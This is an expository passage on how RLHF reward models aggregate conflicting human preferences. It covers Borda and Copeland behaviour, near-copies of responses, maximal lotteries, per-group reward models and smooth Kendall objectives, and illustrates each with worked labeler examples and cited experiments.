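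With complete rankings of m responses, a response's average rank is m minus the average number of responses it beats. Ordering by score therefore matches ordering by average rank, which minimizes the total squared rank distance. The fitted order counts a preference across two places twice as much as one between neighbors, though nobody decided that it should. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training objectives contain such voting rules even when designers mean to stay neutral. Kendall's distance also leads to the Borda winner if agreement means that all labelers share a favorite, so squared rank distance is not the only possible reading.

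### The five-labeler example

When three labelers report ABC and two report BCA, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, B wins 70 percent and C wins 20 percent. B therefore gets the highest score. If we set C's score to 0, A's is about 1.24 and B's is about 1.55.

| Preference | Actual share of labelers | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
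| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predictions add up to the right number of wins for each response, but they get the vote between A and B wrong. No set of scores can match all three vote shares, because A's score would have to be higher than B's and C's by the same amount, and B's score would also have to be much higher than C's.

Further training can make the language model almost certain to give B, even though B's lead is small. If the model was equally likely to give A or B before this training, B becomes 1.4 times as likely as A when β is 1, and 21 times as likely when β is 10.

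Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) tested the same profile in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with colors in place of A, B and C. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favorite color. After standard RLHF, the model almost always named B's color. When they left out C's color, it named A's color instead. The responses were single words and the simulated people followed fixed rankings, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often such profiles occur in practice.

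### When the conditions fail

The proof assumes that the developer knows the whole group's preferences on every pair. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that each labeler usually sees only a few responses and each response reaches only a few labelers, with no guarantee about which labelers judge which responses. Suppose that only the three labelers who report ABC compare A with B, while all five compare the other pairs. A's wins rise from 1.2 to 1.6 and B's fall from 1.4 to 1, so A gets the highest score even though no labeler's ranking has changed.

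Uneven sampling has a similar effect, because a response's score then depends mostly on how it does against the responses that come up most often. B overtakes A only because of the comparisons with C. If the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, B scores highest when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and A scores highest when C makes up less.

The proof also assumes that each response can have any score. A real reward model computes its scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Suppose, for example, that a response's score is a number θ times its word count. Three labelers rank a medium answer of 200 words first, a short one of 100 words second and a long one of 1,000 words last. Two others rank the long answer first, the medium one second and the short one last. All five prefer the medium answer to the short one.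 But the long answer differs from the others by 800 and 900 words, so comparisons with it have the most influence on the fitted θ. Because most labelers rank the long answer last, the best fit has a negative θ, which gives the short answer a higher score than the medium one.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that such violations of unanimous preferences can occur for a wide range of training objectives, including Bradley–Terry, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more flexible reward models. The 2024 paper also offers a rule that avoids the problem by choosing only among orders that the reward model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it favors responses that win the most majority votes. In the length example, that leaves only a positive θ, which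 puts the long answer first even though three of the five labelers rank it last. Neither order is satisfactory, because length poorly describes what these labelers want.

A best-fitting set of scores may not exist. In the five-labeler example, B always beats C, but the scores stay finite because C sometimes beats A and A sometimes beats B. If the two dissenters reported BAC instead, C would lose every comparison, and lowering its score would always improve the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty for scores far from zero. The scores still put the responses in Borda order, because each response's actual wins then equal its predicted wins plus a positive multiple of its score, and that total rises with the score.

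### Majority labels

Developers who collect several labels for a pair often keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. In the five-labeler example, A then has two wins (over B and C), B has one (over C) and C has none, so A gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify the result as Copeland's rule, which orders items by the number of majority votes they win. A Condorcet winner wins all of its votes, so it always comes first.

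Giving each pair a single label looks like data cleaning, but it changes the winner from B to A. B's lead depended on the unanimous preference for B over C, and with single labels, a 5-to-0 vote counts no more than a 3-to-2 vote.

There is some evidence that majority labels are more accurate than single labels when labelers are trying to judge quality. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers chose the better of two summaries. They agreed with each other 72 percent of the time and with the researchers equally often. Taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers to 77 percent. If each labeler had independently agreed with the researchers 72 percent of the time on every pair, the majority would have reached 81 percent. The smaller gain suggests that some pairs were harder than others or that labelers shared some mistakes. The researchers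 agreed with each other on 65 to 80 percent of pairs, depending on difficulty, and on about 95 percent of those they discussed. Much of their original disagreement may therefore have been oversight, although discussion can also lead people to conform.

Many datasets contain only one label per pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that in this case RLHF follows pairwise majorities and puts a Condorcet winner first, but the majority on each pair is then just one person's opinion. If a randomly chosen labeler judges each pair in the five-labeler example, B beats both others 40 percent of the time, A beats both others 36 percent of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24 percent. The fitted order follows the recorded labels, which may not reflect what most labelers prefer.

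*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) compares reward models to Copeland's rule instead of the Borda count. The two comparisons don't conflict in the paper's example, because people there are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and both rules then give the same order.

### Near-copies among the responses

Near-copies among a model's responses can shift the scores of the other responses, as they do under the Borda count. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove this for Bradley–Terry reward models and demonstrate it with descriptions of Paris that focus on romance, art or food.

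GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the descriptions and simulated the labelers, who fell into three groups: 40 percent preferred romance, then art, then food; 30 percent preferred food, then romance, then art; and 30 percent preferred art, then food, then romance. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. One covered these three topics, and the other added restaurants, a near-copy of food. The researchers trained small neural networks on each dataset and averaged the results of 20 runs. Romance had the highest average score in the three-topic dataset, but art had the highest when restaurants were included.

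The Borda count predicts this reversal. The table assumes that labelers follow their group's order exactly and treat restaurants as identical to food.

| Topic | Wins without restaurants | Wins with restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Art | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Food | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Art gains the most because it beats food by 70 to 30, and adding a near-copy of food means that win is counted twice. Romance gains less because it loses to food by 60 to 40.

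A near-copy can also change the result under Kemeny's rule, because these preferences form a majority cycle. Without restaurants, the rule ranks romance first, then art, then food, and contradicts only the majority for food over romance, which has a margin of 20 points. With restaurants, the same order contradicts two 20-point majorities, for a total of 40. Moving romance to last place would contradict only the majority for romance over art, which has a margin of 40, so art ties with romance for first place. Another near-copy would put art ahead.

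Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space and set its weight to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. In their illustration, three points in a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth point close to the third, the third and fourth have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the first two fall slightly. The fit then weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In the Paris experiment, adding restaurants barely changed the weighted scores.

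The proof that this works assumes that labelers are nearly indifferent between near-copies. If everyone agrees that the copy is slightly worse, the remedy can fail. Suppose C in the five-labeler example is a near-copy of B, and the weights are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. A's weighted share of wins is 55 percent and B's is 57.5 percent, so B still scores highest.

Someone must also decide which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the chosen way of representing responses as points. Procaccia and colleagues say their experiment does not show how common near-copies are in practice, because they instructed the model to focus on particular topics.

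### The case for a Borda compromise

The usual argument for the Borda count is that it favors options with broad support. Broad support matters for a chatbot because its default answer goes to everyone, including the people who like that answer least. Halpern and colleagues report the standard criticism that, by rewarding broad support, the Borda count can favor bland responses over distinctive ones.

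The Borda count doesn't always find the best compromise either. Zhao and colleagues give an example that amounts to two labelers who report ACB and one who reports BCA. A gets 4 Borda points, C gets 3 and B gets 2. Suppose the first two labelers value A at 1 and C at 0.9, while the third values A at 0 and C at 0.5. C then has a total value of 2.3 and A has 2. The rankings don't show that the first two labelers value C almost as much as A, so A wins under the Borda count and under the median for every distance.

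In the original example, the three "labelers" are different questions that a model must answer with the same strategy. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that any training method that uses only comparisons can end up far from the best result, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model could use.

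The Borda count also rewards misreporting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. In the five-labeler example, the three labelers who prefer A could falsely rank B last by reporting ACB. B's wins would fall from 1.4 to 0.8, and A would come first with 1.2. Dai and Fleisig consider such strategies less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because RLHF has so many possible responses and aims to score them all rather than choose one winner. The risk is greater when a small group of labelers repeatedly judges the same contested topic.

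### Choosing at random when majorities conflict

A single score for each response always produces an order, even if the majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery avoids imposing an order by picking a response at random. Its probabilities ensure that, on average, at least as many labelers prefer its pick to any other method's pick as prefer the reverse. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so A wins in the five-labeler example. In the three-labeler cycle, each response has a probability of one third.

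For the Paris preferences, the lottery gives romance and food 40 percent each and art 20 percent. An exact copy of food would share food's 40 percent and leave the other probabilities unchanged. Halpern and colleagues caution that a near-copy can change those other probabilities, no matter how closely it resembles the original.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to training. Developers use a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, instead of one that scores each response separately. They train the language model to produce responses that people prefer to those of an opponent, usually an earlier version of itself. In the color experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that a model trained with a method of this kind almost always named the majority's favorite, whether or not they included the third color. When the preferences formed a cycle,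 it named each color about a third of the time, while a model trained with standard RLHF settled on one arbitrary color.

Another argument concerns average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues assume that each labeler's satisfaction with a response lies between 0 and 1 and that labelers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply their choices respond to differences in satisfaction. They report that when η is large, the best response gives at most about η/2 times the average satisfaction of the maximal lottery. No method can guarantee a smaller factor if each labeler provides only one comparison. For the Borda winner, the factor can be η or more.

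These guarantees concern the worst case, and the method has drawbacks. It requires a model that can compare any two responses, and users who ask the same question may get different answers when majorities conflict. It also gives a 51 percent majority as much power as the median does. If three labelers report ABC and two report BCA, the two never see their favorite, B.

### Modeling labelers separately

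Developers can also divide labelers into groups, by demographics or by patterns in their preferences, and fit a reward model to each group instead of looking for one order. In the five-labeler example, one model would learn ABC and the other BCA. The system could then show both favorites, ask users which model suits them, or choose A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent. The last option represents each group in proportion to its size, which a single default cannot do.

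Separate models need more data from each group, and someone has to define the groups. Models for individual users usually have only a handful of comparisons to learn from. Halpern and colleagues also mention the concern that personalized models may reinforce what people already believe.

If each labeler provides one anonymous comparison, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two halves of the population strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each labeler are enough to tell what types of labelers there are and how common each is. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons by the same person, but a developer who breaks it into anonymous pairs can no longer tell that they came from one person.

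Siththaranjan and colleagues keep a single model but have it predict a range of scores for each response. A wide range signals that something missing from the model's input, such as who the labeler is, affects the judgment. They tested this on data in which some labelers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model detected the conflict between the two aims. When the researchers penalized responses with uncertain scores, the model less often preferred unsafe responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules.

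### Training objectives for other distances

A developer who prefers Kendall's distance will have trouble minimizing it directly, because training adjusts scores in small steps and the number of reversed pairs changes only when one score overtakes another. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) therefore replaces the count with a smooth approximation. Each comparison adds σ(−Δ/τ) to the total, where Δ is the preferred response's lead in score and τ is a small positive number. This term is close to 0 if the scores clearly agree with the labeler and close to 1 if they clearly disagree. As τ shrinks, the total approaches the number of disagreements, and the scores that minimize it give the Kemeny order. For complete rankings, minimizing the total also approximately fits a Mallows model with Kendall's distance.

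The Bradley–Terry penalty, by contrast, keeps growing as a wrong lead grows. In the five-labeler example, scoring B only slightly above C would fit the unanimous preference for B over C poorly, so the model widens the gap and raises B above A. With the smooth Kendall objective, a small lead is enough to fit that preference when τ is small.

An and colleagues tested the objective on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options. It came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did, and when they mixed groups with different preferences, it always ranked a Condorcet winner first. But Bradley–Terry also did poorly when a single set of utilities generated all the preferences. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule should agree in that case, so something other than the choice of rule, such as incomplete training, must explain the poor result. The tests used one free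 score per option and no language model. Minimizing Kendall's distance is NP-hard for long lists, and a smooth objective does not remove that difficulty, because training can settle on scores that no small change improves.

Developers can also give more weight to the top of each ranking. Suppose a comparison counts twice in the fit if it includes the labeler's first choice. In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), A and B tie with 6 weighted votes each, B beats C by 8 to 4, and A beats C by 7 to 4. B therefore gets the highest score, whereas A gets it when all comparisons have equal weight. *MoPLEx* instead uses a Mallows model with larger penalties for disagreements near the top of a ranking. Both approaches need the labelers' complete rankings, and the developer has to justify the weights.

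### Factual and contested tasks

Suppose labelers are judging which of four explanations of a formula is correct. If they share one standard of quality and their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda count, Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule all produce the same order, given enough labels. The choice of distance then matters mainly when labels are scarce. Kendall's distance is a reasonable default unless questions with known answers show a different pattern of mistakes. Using majority labels does little harm in this case. No distance can correct a mistake that most labelers make, so an automatic check is better where one exists.

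For a contested question, such as how a chatbot should discuss euthanasia, the distance should reflect how strongly people would object to the result. The Cayley, Hamming and Ulam distances are unsuitable because they ignore how far an answer moves between rankings. The remaining options are Kendall's distance, which lets the majority decide between A and B, and the squared rank distance, which gives weight to the two labelers who put A last.

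If everyone will get the same answer and the responses are really different, the squared rank distance is easier to justify, because it considers how far down each labeler ranked that answer. If the list contains near-copies, its estimate of how strongly people object is unreliable, and Kendall's distance is safer. A developer who keeps the individual rankings can compute the order each distance gives for each prompt and review the prompts where the two disagree. This can't be done with majority labels alone, because the Borda order depends on the size of each majority.
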